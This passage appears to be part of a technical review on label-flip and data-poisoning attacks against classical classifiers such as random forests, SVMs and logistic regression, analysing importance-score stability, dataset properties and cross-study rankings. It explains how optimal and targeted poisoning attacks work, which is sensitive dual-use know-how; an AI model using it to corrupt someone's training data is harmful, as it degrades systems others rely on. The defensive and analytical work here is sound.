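The study did not repeat its runs, so it does not show how much the scores would change if someone retrained the same model on the same data. The support vector machine's top score on Iris fell from 0.90 to 0.78 and then rose to 0.86 with more flips, which suggests that a change of 0.08 may be ordinary variation between runs.

A rough calculation shows how much scores could vary in a small forest. Suppose the top feature scores 0.9 in two thirds of the trees, and 0.2 in the rest because the random choice of features left it out of the first split. The average is 0.67, close to the clean Iris forest, and the standard deviation between trees is 0.33. The difference between two forests of three trees, trained on the same data, has a standard deviation of 0.27. With 100 trees it is 0.05. Chance could easily explain the Iris forest's drop from 0.66 to 0.52 with three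 trees, the number in the surrogate forest, but with 100 the drop would be convincing evidence of an effect. The steady decline in both the tree and the forest is weak evidence that the effect is real.

Wang, Yang and Luo (2016), in *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance*, defined intrinsic stability as the agreement between feature rankings in repeated runs with the same data and settings. Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025), in *optRF*, trained each forest ten times on 45 sets of plant and animal genetic data and found that the number of trees strongly affected intrinsic stability in every set. Their data had far more features than observations, a harder case than Iris.

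Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, note that a random forest generally needs many more trees for stable importance scores than for stable predictions. They quote Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler, who created the method and sometimes ran 5,000 trees for this reason.

### Correlated features

If two features are nearly identical, a tree's choice between them at each split is close to random. Porvatov and colleagues point out that this choice may hardly affect the predictions, but it determines which feature's importance score increases. Importance scores can therefore change a lot while accuracy stays the same, even on clean data.

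Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking based on a single model can avoid this instability. If two features are interchangeable, then for every good model that relies more on the first, there is an equally good one that relies more on the second. A ranking that reflects each model correctly must therefore differ between the two models, unless it allows ties. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

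The gap between correlated features' importance scores depends on the model. In gradient boosting, the first tree picks one of the features and later trees fit the remaining error, so the feature picked first keeps a higher score. In theory, the ratio of the scores for two features with correlation ρ is 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5 to 1 when ρ is 0.9. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the gap shrinks as trees are added. Averaging Shapley scores over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of reversed rankings below 1%, with interchangeable features reported as ties.

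Correlated features also cause problems for permutation scores, even when the held-out labels are clean. Shuffling one of two similar features may reduce accuracy only slightly because the model can still use the other, so both can look unimportant. Shuffling also produces unrealistic inputs, such as a patient with an adult's weight and an infant's height, and *TRIP* warns that scores based on such inputs can mislead.

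Someone who sees a new top feature after poisoning should therefore check how often the top feature changes when the model is retrained on clean data. Poisoning can also cause a real change in the top feature. In the earlier example where a second feature matched the flipped label, one flip moved all the importance from the first feature to the second, while accuracy fell by only 10 points.

### Measurements after corrupted training

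Few published experiments measure importance scores after corrupting the training data of classical classifiers. In *AI-Enabled Digital Phenotyping for Personalized Risk Stratification in Internet Gaming Disorder*, researchers simulated 1,000 video-game players with four features each and labelled the top fifth as being at elevated risk. They flipped up to 20% of the labels, in equal numbers from each class, and trained a forest of 100 trees.

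The forest's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random high-risk player above a random low-risk one, fell from 0.990 to 0.670. Most of this drop probably came from the test labels, which were flipped too. At the 20% rate, half of the truly high-risk players and an eighth of the others had the wrong label. Even perfect predictions of the true classes would be expected to score only about 0.69 against those labels.

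The frequency with which a player switched between applications had the highest impurity score at every flip rate. It also had the highest permutation score except at 10% flips, where late-night play ranked first. The two features had a correlation of 0.67 and similar scores at 5% flips (44% and 41% of the total impurity decrease), so one change in rank is weak evidence that permutation scores are less stable than impurity scores. The permutation scores also used the flipped test labels. If both classes in a two-class test set have the same flip rate ε, random flips multiply every expected drop in accuracy by 1 − 2ε. This leaves the expected ranking unchanged but makes small differences harder to detect.

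Ayad and colleagues also compared six methods of explaining individual predictions on their artificial data. Inverted labels most affected Tree Interpreter, which adds up the changes in the predicted probability along an input's path through the tree. LIME and a similar method, which fit a simple model to the predictions near an input, were the least affected by label noise and correlation. However, both gave too much importance to irrelevant features, so a score may be wrong even if poisoning doesn't change it.

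Outside classical classifiers, *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms* (2025) reports Shapley values for a model of agents' strategies in a simulated swarm. The average Shapley values over 100 test samples differed significantly from the clean model's when 30% or 40% of the training data was poisoned, but not at 20%. A test on 100 samples could easily miss a small change at 20%.

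Some studies alter inputs at test time instead of the training data. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained forests and boosted trees on network-security data, then changed each feature of the test inputs by up to 0.3 standard deviations. In one attack on a phishing dataset, the accuracy of the boosted trees hardly changed while their Shapley values shifted. The model was the same throughout, so the result shows that explanations can differ between nearby inputs, but not how poisoned training would change them.

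## Properties of the dataset that change the loss

An attack that ruins a classifier on one dataset may barely affect the same classifier on another. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained linear support vector machines on seven datasets and added three poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. The best attack raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails by 31.9 percentage points, but raised the error of a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s by only 2.4 points. Four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, so the difference seemed to come from the data. Earlier work on attacks against overall accuracy had not explained this variation.

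### The best attack on two bell curves

Suya and colleagues began with a case they could solve exactly. It has one feature and two equally common classes, each normally distributed with standard deviation σ, whose means are a distance *d* apart. The attacker knows the data and the training method, and adds κ poisoned points per clean point, with either label and any value between −*u* and *u*. Training minimises the hinge loss with the slope restricted to 1 or −1, so it determines only the position of the boundary and which side is labelled B.

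They proved that the attacker needs only two kinds of point: points at −*u* labelled B and points at *u* labelled A, where A is the class with the lower mean. These lie as far as possible on the wrong side, where the hinge loss is largest. Suppose the two means are equally far from zero. An attacker with enough reach splits the points equally between the two ends and reverses the classifier, so that it calls low values B and high values A. This works when

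$$
L_{\text{correct}}+\kappa(1+u)\;\ge\;L_{\text{reversed}},
$$

where the two *L*s are the average hinge losses of the clean points under each orientation. A poisoned point adds a loss of 1 + *u* to the correct orientation and nothing to the reversed one. The error after a reversal is Φ(*d*/2σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

If the attacker cannot reverse the classifier, the best choice is to put every poisoned point at one end and push the boundary sideways by a distance *s*. The error is then

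$$
\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s-d}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2s-d}{2\sigma}\right).
$$

The boundary stops where the pull of the clean points balances the pull of the poisoned ones.

### Doubling the distance between the classes

Suppose σ is 1 and the attacker adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, the same contamination rate as with the far outlier. If the means are 2 apart, the average loss on the clean points is 0.40 under the correct orientation and 2.01 under the reversed one. With *u* = 20, the poisoned points add 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 to the loss of the correct orientation. The total of 2.50 exceeds 2.01, so training reverses the classifier. If the means are 4 apart, the clean losses are 0.08 and 3.00. The total for the correct orientation is then 2.18, which is still lower than 3.00, and the attacker can only push the boundary sideways by 0.41.

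| Distance between means | Clean error | Poisoned error, *u* = 10 | Poisoned error, *u* = 20 | Poisoned error, *u* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 16.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |

With *u* = 20, doubling the distance cuts the accuracy loss from 68 points to 0.9. With *u* = 10, the loss barely changes, rising from 0.8 to 0.9 points. With *u* = 30, the attacker reverses both classifiers, and accuracy falls further for the better-separated classes because it started higher. Separation helps mainly because the attacker needs a longer reach to reverse the classifier, here about 28 instead of about 15.

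A real support vector machine can also shrink its slope, as it did in the ten-point example. When Suya and colleagues allowed this in simulations, the error rose gradually as *u* grew, and it rose more when the classes were close together relative to their spread.

### Measured separability, spread and constraint size

Real datasets have many features, so Suya and colleagues project each point *x* onto the weights *w* of the clean classifier and measure three quantities along that line:

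$$
\text{Sep}=\big|\mathrm{E}_A[w\cdot x]-\mathrm{E}_B[w\cdot x]\big|,\qquad
\text{SD}=\sqrt{s_A\,\mathrm{Var}_A[w\cdot x]+s_B\,\mathrm{Var}_B[w\cdot x]},
$$

$$
\text{Size}=\max_{x\in C}\,w\cdot x-\min_{x\in C}\,w\cdot x .
$$

E and Var are the mean and variance within a class, *s* is a class's share of the data, and *C* is the region where poisoned points may lie, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Multiplying *w* by a constant changes Sep, SD and Size but not the predictions, so the comparison between datasets uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Datasets with high ratios should have small losses.

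| Dataset | Clean error | Increase after poisoning | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

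Unlike the clean error, the two ratios follow the losses closely. Removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary made the filter almost perfect on clean data, but poisoning did just as much harm as before.

The ratios above use only the test points that the clean classifier gets right. Adult fits the pattern less well when all test points are included. Its Sep/SD drops to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, although Adult lost only a tenth as much accuracy. Its Sep/Size of 0.18 is still between those of the MNIST pairs 1–7 and 4–9. The seven datasets come from only four independent sources, because three are MNIST pairs and two are versions of Enron.

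Changing one dataset step by step gives better evidence of cause and effect. Suya and colleagues allowed poisoned images of 1s and 7s to have pixel values up to 10 instead of 1. The clean data and Sep/SD stayed the same, but the error increase grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points. In a second test, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the error increase grew to 8.1 points. Sep/Size also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, but when it reached 0.12 in the pixel test, the error increase was only 3.6 points. The crowding near the boundary therefore probably raised the error apart from its effect on Sep/Size.

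This doesn't prove that the digits are safe. For any linear classifier trained with a suitable convex loss, Suya and colleagues proved that the error after the best possible attack is at most the clean model's average loss plus κ times the clean model's largest possible loss on a poisoned point. This holds because training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that total cannot exceed the clean model's total on the same data. For the digits 1 and 7, the tightest limit they computed was about 20%, while the best known attack reached 3.6%. On Enron, some attacks were less effective with more poisoned points, which would never happen with an optimal attack.

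The ratios also don't reliably predict how much poisoning raises the error when the classifiers differ. A deep network on CIFAR-10 photographs had higher values of both ratios than a small network on MNIST, but published attacks raised its error by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for the small network.

### Groups within a dataset

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) asked why some groups within a dataset are easier to attack than others. They generated 1,430 two-feature datasets, using ten random seeds for each combination of 13 levels of class separation and 11 levels of label noise. They counted how many points an attacker had to add before a linear support vector machine misclassified half of a chosen cluster.

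Nearly all clusters in poorly separated data were easy to attack. In one such dataset, the largest attack shown needed poisoned points equal to 3.5% of the clean data. In a well-separated dataset, attacks needed between just over 5% and just under 36%, depending on the cluster. Neither a cluster's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted how many poisoned points were needed. The best predictor was how much the loss on the clean data would rise if the boundary moved far enough to misclassify the cluster. A cluster at the edge of its class takes few poisoned points to attack because the boundary can move past it without affecting other points. The rise in loss also predicted how many poisoned points were needed to attack 2,736 demographic groups in the Adult data.

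### Three datasets that differ in everything

Paracha and colleagues proposed other explanations after their experiments with farthest-point flips. They concluded that more classes and larger datasets reduce the damage, while imbalance and noise increase it. Their three datasets cannot separate these causes:

| | Iris | ISIC | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Points | 170 | 603 | 70,000 |
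| Features | 4 | 20 | 784 |
| Share of the largest class | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Decision tree's loss, 25% flips | 31.6 | 17.9 | 15.2 |

The numbers of classes, data points and features all rise from left to right, so any of the three could equally explain why the tree's loss falls. The datasets rank differently for other classifiers. With three neighbours and 25% of labels flipped, the nearest-neighbour method lost 12.8 points on MNIST but only 4.0 on ISIC, the most imbalanced dataset, where always answering "benign" scores nearly as well as the unpoisoned classifier.

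The evidence that ISIC is noisy is also weak. It consists of a plot and a correlation of −0.014 between features. A correlation near zero is not evidence of wrong labels, and the correlation for MNIST, 0.009, is also near zero.

### Number of classes

As Drory and colleagues' voting formula implies, more classes help against random flips if the wrong labels are spread evenly. With *c* classes, the correct label keeps its lead in a pure region as long as

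$$
\varepsilon<1-\frac1c ,
$$

which is 50% for two classes, 67% for three and 90% for ten. If the wrong labels all agree, the limit is 50% however many classes there are.

Poisoning can do more damage to linear classifiers when there are more classes. Suya and colleagues collected published attacks on all ten MNIST digits at the same 3% poisoning rate. These attacks raised the error of a support vector machine by 8.0 percentage points and that of logistic regression by 22.9, compared with at most 6.6 and 5.8 for the three pairs of digits. With ten classes, an attacker can concentrate on the two that are hardest to separate. The comparison is not fully controlled, because different teams ran the attacks and the ten-class support vector machine had a filter against outliers.

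The number of classes cannot fully explain the differences in loss. Paracha and colleagues used only two-class datasets in their random-flip experiments, yet a random forest lost 8.5 points on UNSW-NB15 and 5.2 on BotDroid, another security dataset.

### How a small class is overwhelmed

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 950 healthy and 50 ill. If someone flips 30 labels at random, a contamination rate of 3%, about 28 of them will belong to healthy patients and 2 to ill ones.

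| | Labelled healthy | Labelled ill |
|---|---|---|
| Truly healthy | 922 | 28 |
| Truly ill | 2 | 48 |
| Share of false members | 0.2% | 37% |

More than a third of the "ill" class is now false. Naive Bayes, which fits each class separately, would suffer in particular.

Class imbalance can make an attack more damaging to the smaller class and harder to notice in overall accuracy. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could relabel 30 of the 50 ill patients as healthy. Among patients who resemble them, 60% of the labels would then be "healthy", so a vote over many neighbours would miss nearly every case. Overall accuracy could still fall by no more than 5 points, because only 5% of patients are ill. In a class of 500, the same 30 flips would mislabel only 6% of the patients.

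Similarly, in the ISIC data, the smallest class grew from 2% of the lesions to 7% after 15% of the labels were flipped, according to the class shares that Paracha and colleagues list for naive Bayes. Even allowing for rounding, at least 60% of the lesions then in that class must have been mislabeled.

### Sample size

A larger dataset protects against a fixed number of bad points, but not necessarily against a fixed proportion. Suya and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that as the sample grows, the error under the best attack approaches its value for the underlying distribution. So at a constant contamination rate, the loss settles at a level that more data will not reduce.

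The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2022, leads to a similar conclusion for targeted attacks. Suppose the training set has *N* points, and the most efficient learner needs *n* clean points to classify a given input correctly. They conjectured that the best defence can tolerate a number of poisoned points proportional to *N*/*n*. The tolerable share of the training set is then proportional to 1/*n*, regardless of *N*. Suya and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for overall accuracy, because one set of poisoned points may not be able to spoil many different predictions at once.

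A model with many features can fit a small sample too closely. On the images of dogs and fish, attackers who knew the test set raised the test error from 0.8% to 31.8%, while the error on the clean training images reached only 6.5%. Suya and colleagues attribute the gap to the small sample and the large number of features. Much of that damage would probably not appear on new images.

### Number of features

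*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) analyses how extra features help an attacker even when training includes a defence. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the points. One robust alternative replaces this average with the geometric median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. A minority of points cannot move the median arbitrarily far.

An attacker can still make training stop at almost any chosen weights by adding *P* points whose gradients are zero there. The geometric median is then also zero, provided that the honest gradients, each scaled to length 1, add up to a vector no longer than *P*. With many features, honest gradients point in nearly unrelated directions and largely cancel. Hoang proved that with *D* features and *H* honest points, the attack almost always works if

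$$
\frac{P}{H}\ge\frac{13}{\sqrt D}.
$$

That is 13 poisoned points per 100 honest ones with 10,000 features, and one per 100 with 1.7 million.

The theorem applies to linear and logistic regression, and it assumes that honest points are equally likely to lie in every direction, which rules out two separate clusters. For 10,000 features, it also requires more than 500 million honest points. Hoang's simulations used only 5,000 honest points, ten seeds, and two other robust averages. As the number of features grew, the error first fell and then rose, and more poison lowered the best number of features. However, Hoang inserted harmful gradients directly, and real points with bounded features might not be able to produce them.

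A limit on feature values would not stop Hoang's attack on linear regression, because the poisoned points can have features that look exactly like those of honest points. The attack works because its points all favour the same weights. In Nakayama's high-dimensional analysis, by contrast, outliers in unrelated directions became harmless. Hoang also estimates that label flips are weaker than freely chosen points by a factor of √*D*, because they do not change the features.

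### Existing label noise

Labels that are already wrong can make later flips more harmful. Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong at random, and 15% of all labels are then flipped at random. Some of the new flips undo old errors, so 22% of the labels end up wrong. In a region where every point truly belongs to the same class, a vote of five neighbours would then be wrong 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% before the new flips. The new flips therefore reduce accuracy by 6.6 points, whereas on clean labels they would reduce it by 2.7. Both losses would shrink with more neighbours.

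Rose and colleagues varied existing noise directly in their artificial datasets. As noise increased, attackers generally needed fewer poisoned points to make the classifier misclassify a cluster. However, this measures only the number of points needed for a targeted attack, and it excludes clusters that the clean model already misclassified. Overall accuracy can behave differently. Adult had by far the highest clean error of the seven benchmark datasets, but it was among the three that lost the least accuracy.

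## Which classifiers lost most in published comparisons

Because losses differ so much between datasets, classifiers can be ranked only by using experiments that poison the same data for several of them. Paracha and colleagues did this with farthest-point flips in one study and random flips in another. Khan and Abusaqer used random flips on images of digits and clothing. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) covers both kinds of flip on digits, small photographs and AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023) trained network-attack detectors on the KDD'99 dataset in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) trained Windows malware detectors in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*.

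The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points, largest first. A negative loss means that accuracy rose. XGBoost is a widely used gradient-boosting program.

| Study | Data | Flipped points | ε | Accuracy loss | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracha and colleagues | Iris | Farthest | 15% | Naive Bayes 56.1 (doubtful), nearest neighbours 22.8, forest 17.5, tree 12.3 | Not stated |
| Paracha and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | Random | 15% | Tree 15.0, forest 8.5, nearest neighbours (*k* = 5) 4.7 | Not stated |
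| Khan and Abusaqer | MNIST | Random | 20% | Logistic regression 7.05, linear support vector machine 4.95, forest 0.75 | 1 |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Clothing images | Random | 20% | Linear support vector machine 6.00, logistic regression 5.00, forest 0.20 | 1 |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | MNIST | Random | 10% | Logistic regression 3.90, linear support vector machine 2.98, forest 0.21 | 3 |
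| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | AG News | Random | 10% | Logistic regression 8.85, linear support vector machine 8.52, forest 0.52 | 3 |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | MNIST | Most confident | 10% | Logistic regression 6.90, linear support vector machine 4.18, forest 3.91 | 3 |
| *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* | AG News | Most confident | 10% | Forest 13.68, linear support vector machine 9.61, logistic regression 7.56 | 3 |
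| Butt and colleagues | KDD'99 | Random | 20% | Forest 1.6, support vector machine −0.1, logistic regression −1.2, XGBoost −3.3 | Not stated |
| Butt and colleagues | KDD'99 | Near the boundary | Not stated | Logistic regression 30.9, support vector machine 27.8, forest −0.3, XGBoost −1.0 | Not stated |
| Aryal and colleagues | Windows files | Random | 20% | Tree 19.4, support vector machine 16.6, nearest neighbours 15.3, logistic regression 14.8, forest 10.9 | Not stated |

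The losses from *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* are its clean accuracies minus its poisoned accuracies. For the linear models under random flips, the paper reports smaller losses that don't match those accuracies. For example, it reports a loss of 8.01 points for logistic regression on AG News, but the accuracies differ by 8.85.

### Wrong labels in a test set

Aryal and colleagues report large losses for all five classical models in the table, but wrong test labels probably account for much of the damage. They write that they flipped only training labels. Their own figures contradict this, because a model's accuracy *a*, recall *R* and precision *Q* together fix the share of the test set that belongs to the scored class, here the harmless files:

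$$
s=\frac{1-a}{1-2R+R/Q}.
$$

Recall is the share of harmless files that the model labels harmless, and precision is the share of files labelled harmless that are in fact harmless. For the nearest-neighbour method, the forest and the support vector machine, the formula gives a test set with 35% harmless files before the attack, 38% with 10% flips and 41% with 20% flips. The share would stay at 35% in a clean test set, but flipping 10% and then 20% of the test labels in each class would produce this rise.

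An undamaged logistic regression tested on 10% wrong labels would appear to lose 8.5 points, close to the reported loss of 9.1 at that rate. These results therefore can't rank the classifiers. Aryal and colleagues describe trees and forests as robust, apparently because both kept a training accuracy of 96.8% with 10% flips. Training accuracy counts the flipped labels as correct, so it mainly shows how well the trees memorised them.

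The same formula gives an attack share of 56.9% in every run by Butt and colleagues, which suggests that their test labels stayed clean. Three of their four classical models became more accurate after 20% random flips, although the text describes a significant decrease for all four. A neural network in the same study scored 99.4% on validation data and 86.6% on the test set, so the test connections evidently differ from the training ones. A model that fits the training data less closely can therefore do better on the test set.

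### Rankings that repeat and rankings that don't

Under random label flips, the forest lost less than both linear models in every comparison by Khan and Abusaqer and in *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models*, nine in all across four datasets. The two studies agree closely where they overlap. With 10% of the MNIST labels flipped, logistic regression lost 4.15 points in one study and 3.90 in the other, the linear support vector machine lost 3.55 and 2.98, and the forest lost 0.35 and 0.21.

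The order of the two linear models is less stable. On digits, logistic regression lost more at 10% and 20% flips, but the support vector machine lost slightly more at 5%, by seven test images out of 2,000. On clothing images, the support vector machine lost more at every rate.

Forests do not always have this advantage. In the KDD'99 experiment, the forest was the only classical model that lost accuracy under random label flips. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a forest was the most accurate of its classic models on clean data but less robust than a support vector machine. The forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of labels were flipped. If a forest's trees outvote scattered errors, its accuracy should fall little at first and then faster, as it did for the single forests tested by Anisetti and colleagues.

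The number of classes probably explains part of the variation, since random flips spread the wrong labels over more classes, making them less likely to outvote the correct one. At a 20% flip rate, for example, a vote of five neighbouring points is wrong 5.8% of the time with two classes but about 1.4% with ten. Forests lost less than one point on the four- and ten-class datasets at random-flip rates of up to 20%. On two-class data, they lost 8.5 points on UNSW-NB15 and 5.2 on BotDroid, and the forests tested by Anisetti and colleagues lost between 6 and 8 points at 20% flips.

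The farthest-point study ranks trees and forests first and nearest neighbours and naive Bayes last. On Iris with 25% of labels flipped, the nearest-neighbour method lost 23 of the 57 test flowers, naive Bayes 21 and the tree 18. The order was similar at 15%, but the gaps were wider.

The ranking does not clearly hold on the study's other datasets. On the ISIC skin lesions with 25% of labels flipped, the forest lost about 26 points and the tree 18, while the nearest-neighbour method lost 3 to 8, depending on *k*. The study's text gives a poisoned accuracy of 63% for nearest neighbours, which would mean a larger loss than the table shows. On MNIST, the tree lost 15.2 points and the three-neighbour method 12.8, but the nearest-neighbour figures for MNIST are unreliable because of the apparent copying error involving CTU-13.

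Nearest neighbours also did better in the random-flip study than their reputation suggests. On UNSW-NB15 at 15% flips, they lost 7.4, 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points with 3, 5, 10 and 15 neighbours, all less than the forest's 8.5. Paracha and colleagues nevertheless rank them as the most affected model after the tree. On all four datasets in the study, losses at both 15% and 25% flips were much smaller with 15 neighbours than with three.

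The nearest-neighbour losses also suggest, as the naive Bayes class shares did, that about 22% of the labels were wrong when the stated rate was 15%. On CIC-IDS-2017, where the nearest-neighbour method was more than 99% accurate on clean data, independent flips at 15% should lower accuracy by about 6.1 points with three neighbours and 2.7 with five. At 22%, the expected losses are 12.4 and 7.4 points, closer to the reported 10.9 and 6.6.

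Naive Bayes cannot be ranked with confidence. It did very badly under farthest-point flips on Iris, but Paracha and colleagues describe it and the support vector machine as less affected by random flips on some datasets. On CIC-IDS-2017, they report that both models lost 35.14 points of accuracy as the flips increased from 20% to 25%. The identical drops add to the suspicion that one model's results were copied to the other by mistake.

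### Why forests resist some flips and not others

Random forest lost 0.21 points on MNIST in one experiment and 13.68 on AG News in another, but the two experiments used different attacks as well as different data. On AG News alone, flipping the labels of the most confidently classified articles instead of random ones raised the forest's loss from 0.52 to 13.68 points. Averaged over all three datasets, the same change raised it from 0.3 to 7.2. The linear models' losses changed much less, from 5.3 to 5.8 points for logistic regression and from 5.2 to 5.9 for the support vector machine.

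If a word appears in 200 articles, all about sport, random flips at 10% relabel about 20 of them, roughly seven for each of the other three topics. A tree that groups these articles together still predicts sport, because 180 labels remain correct. But if a surrogate model is most confident about articles with this word, and the attacker relabels 120 of them as business, business outnumbers sport by 120 to 80. Most trees that use the word then make the same mistake of predicting business.

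Such concentrations are possible even at a 10% contamination rate. The AG News training set had at most 15,000 articles, or about 3,750 per topic. If all 1,500 flips fell on one topic, they would change 40% of its labels. The paper gives no breakdown by topic. Its explanation is that flipping confident points may change the early splits, which then misdirect everything below them. This could happen alongside the local majorities in the example.

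Voting among its trees does not protect a forest from a wrong label at the exact point being classified. Alparslan (2026) tested this on 30 two-class datasets in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. The study mainly examined neural networks that predict from a table of labelled rows without being trained on them, but it also retrained three ordinary classifiers. For each chosen test row, Alparslan replaced one random training row with an exact copy of the test row under the wrong label. Training sets had between 432 and about 2,400 rows, so the copy made up at most 0.23% of the data.

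That single copy reversed 98.7% of the forest's previously correct predictions for the chosen rows, but only 1.8% of logistic regression's. Copies with the correct label reversed no predictions. The flipped point at 9 had the same effect on the forest in the ten-point example. Under random flips, such errors reduce general accuracy only slightly, because a new input rarely coincides with a flipped point.

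These percentages measure how often attacks on a single chosen input succeed, so they are not comparable with accuracy losses. They show that a forest can rank first for overall accuracy when labels are flipped at random, yet last when an attacker targets a specific input. Logistic regression shows the opposite pattern because one row among hundreds can barely move its boundary, while many wrong labels together can distort all of its weights.

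### Settings that could change the ranking

The AG News forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10, so each tree could test at most ten words before classifying an article, whereas logistic regression could use all 5,000. This limit may explain why the forest reached only 76.8% on clean articles, compared with 88.4% for logistic regression. It may also have increased the damage from flipped labels, since a model that relies on a few words has little other evidence when those words become associated with the wrong labels. Deeper trees might use more words, but they could also fit more of the flipped labels. The experiment would have to be repeated without the limit to show which effect is larger.

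On MNIST, the depth limit seems to matter little under random flips. The depth-limited forest reached 94.3% on clean digits and lost 0.21 points at 10% flips. Khan and Abusaqer mention no depth limit for their forest of 100 trees, which reached 94.75% and lost 0.35 points. The difference between the two losses could easily be chance.

The number of trees is a more serious problem in the farthest-point study. If the attacked forest was as small as the three-tree surrogate, its size may explain why it lost more accuracy than a single tree on Iris, although the difference was only three flowers.

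How much linear models lose also depends on their settings. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* used *C* = 5 for both of its linear models, which penalises large weights only weakly. With 5,000 word features and four topics, logistic regression had about 20,000 weights and at most 15,000 training articles, so it could fit many individual flipped labels. A stronger penalty might have reduced its loss of 8.85 points under random flips and narrowed the gap to the forest.

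Feature scaling visibly affected clean accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer standardised every pixel, which magnifies pixels that are almost always blank, and their linear support vector machine reached only 84.0% on clean digits. The linear support vector machine in *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* reached 90.5% with pixels scaled between 0 and 1 and more training images. But the two models' accuracy losses at 10% random flips differed by only 0.6 points, so scaling is unlikely to explain why the forest did better in both studies.

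Scaling may have caused a larger error in the malware study. Its decision tree was 99.96% accurate on the clean training data but only 59.65% accurate on the test set. Labelling every file malicious would have been about 65% accurate. Aryal and colleagues blame overfitting, but the nearest-neighbour method reached 97.4% on the same files. They may have scaled the training and test data separately, which would have put the tree's exact thresholds in the wrong places.

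A model with low accuracy on clean data also has less accuracy to lose. On CIFAR-10, the three models in *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* started at 32% to 41%, where random guessing would give 10%. When the attack flipped the labels of the most confident points, the forest lost the most accuracy, 4.1 percentage points, and the support vector machine lost 3.8. But the support vector machine lost a larger share of its margin over random guessing, 17% compared with 13% for the forest.

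When choosing a classifier, the accuracy that remains after poisoning matters as well as the loss. With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, Khan and Abusaqer's forest still scored 94.0%, more than logistic regression scored on clean data (90.05%). On AG News, however, random flips barely reduced the forest's accuracy, but its 76.3% was still below the poisoned logistic regression's 79.6%.

### Gradient boosting in recent comparisons

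Few comparisons include gradient boosting, and they disagree about whether it behaves like a random forest. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, a gradient boosting machine was highly accurate and strongly resisted label flips, much like a neural network, while the forest declined steadily. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) found that XGBoost and a forest responded similarly. Its models learned from data held by several participants, so the result may be less relevant to ordinary training.

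Alparslan found that one mislabelled copy reversed 52% of the correct predictions made by CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program. That share was far lower than for the forest and far higher than for logistic regression. It was at most a quarter on two datasets and more than half on two others. Small learning steps may protect some predictions.

XGBoost appears to do best in the experiment by Butt and colleagues, where flipping labels near the decision boundary ruined logistic regression and the support vector machine but did not harm XGBoost or the forest. The support vector machine classified every connection as an attack, a collapse like the one the far outlier caused in the ten-point example. But Butt and colleagues do not report how many labels they flipped. If they chose which labels to flip using each model's own boundary, the tree-based models may have received far fewer flips,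 because they tend to predict nearly all their training points with high confidence.

None of these comparisons includes AdaBoost, which is more sensitive to mislabelled points, so good results for XGBoost or CatBoost do not apply to it.

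## Reducing the loss through settings, robust fitting and filtering

Changing a classifier's settings is the easiest way to protect it. Replacing the fitting method takes more work, while filters and voting ensembles need either trusted data or several models. All of these remedies can reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Settings

Scaling by the median and quartiles takes almost no extra work. The user subtracts each feature's median and divides by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. On the ten clean points this range is 5.5. The far outlier triples the full range but raises the interquartile range only to 6. If the useless second feature in the earlier nearest-neighbour example is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after this scaling, with the outlier present, the new input at 9 is 0.62 from the B point and 0.67 from the A point. The B point, which is the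 correct neighbour, is therefore still the nearest.

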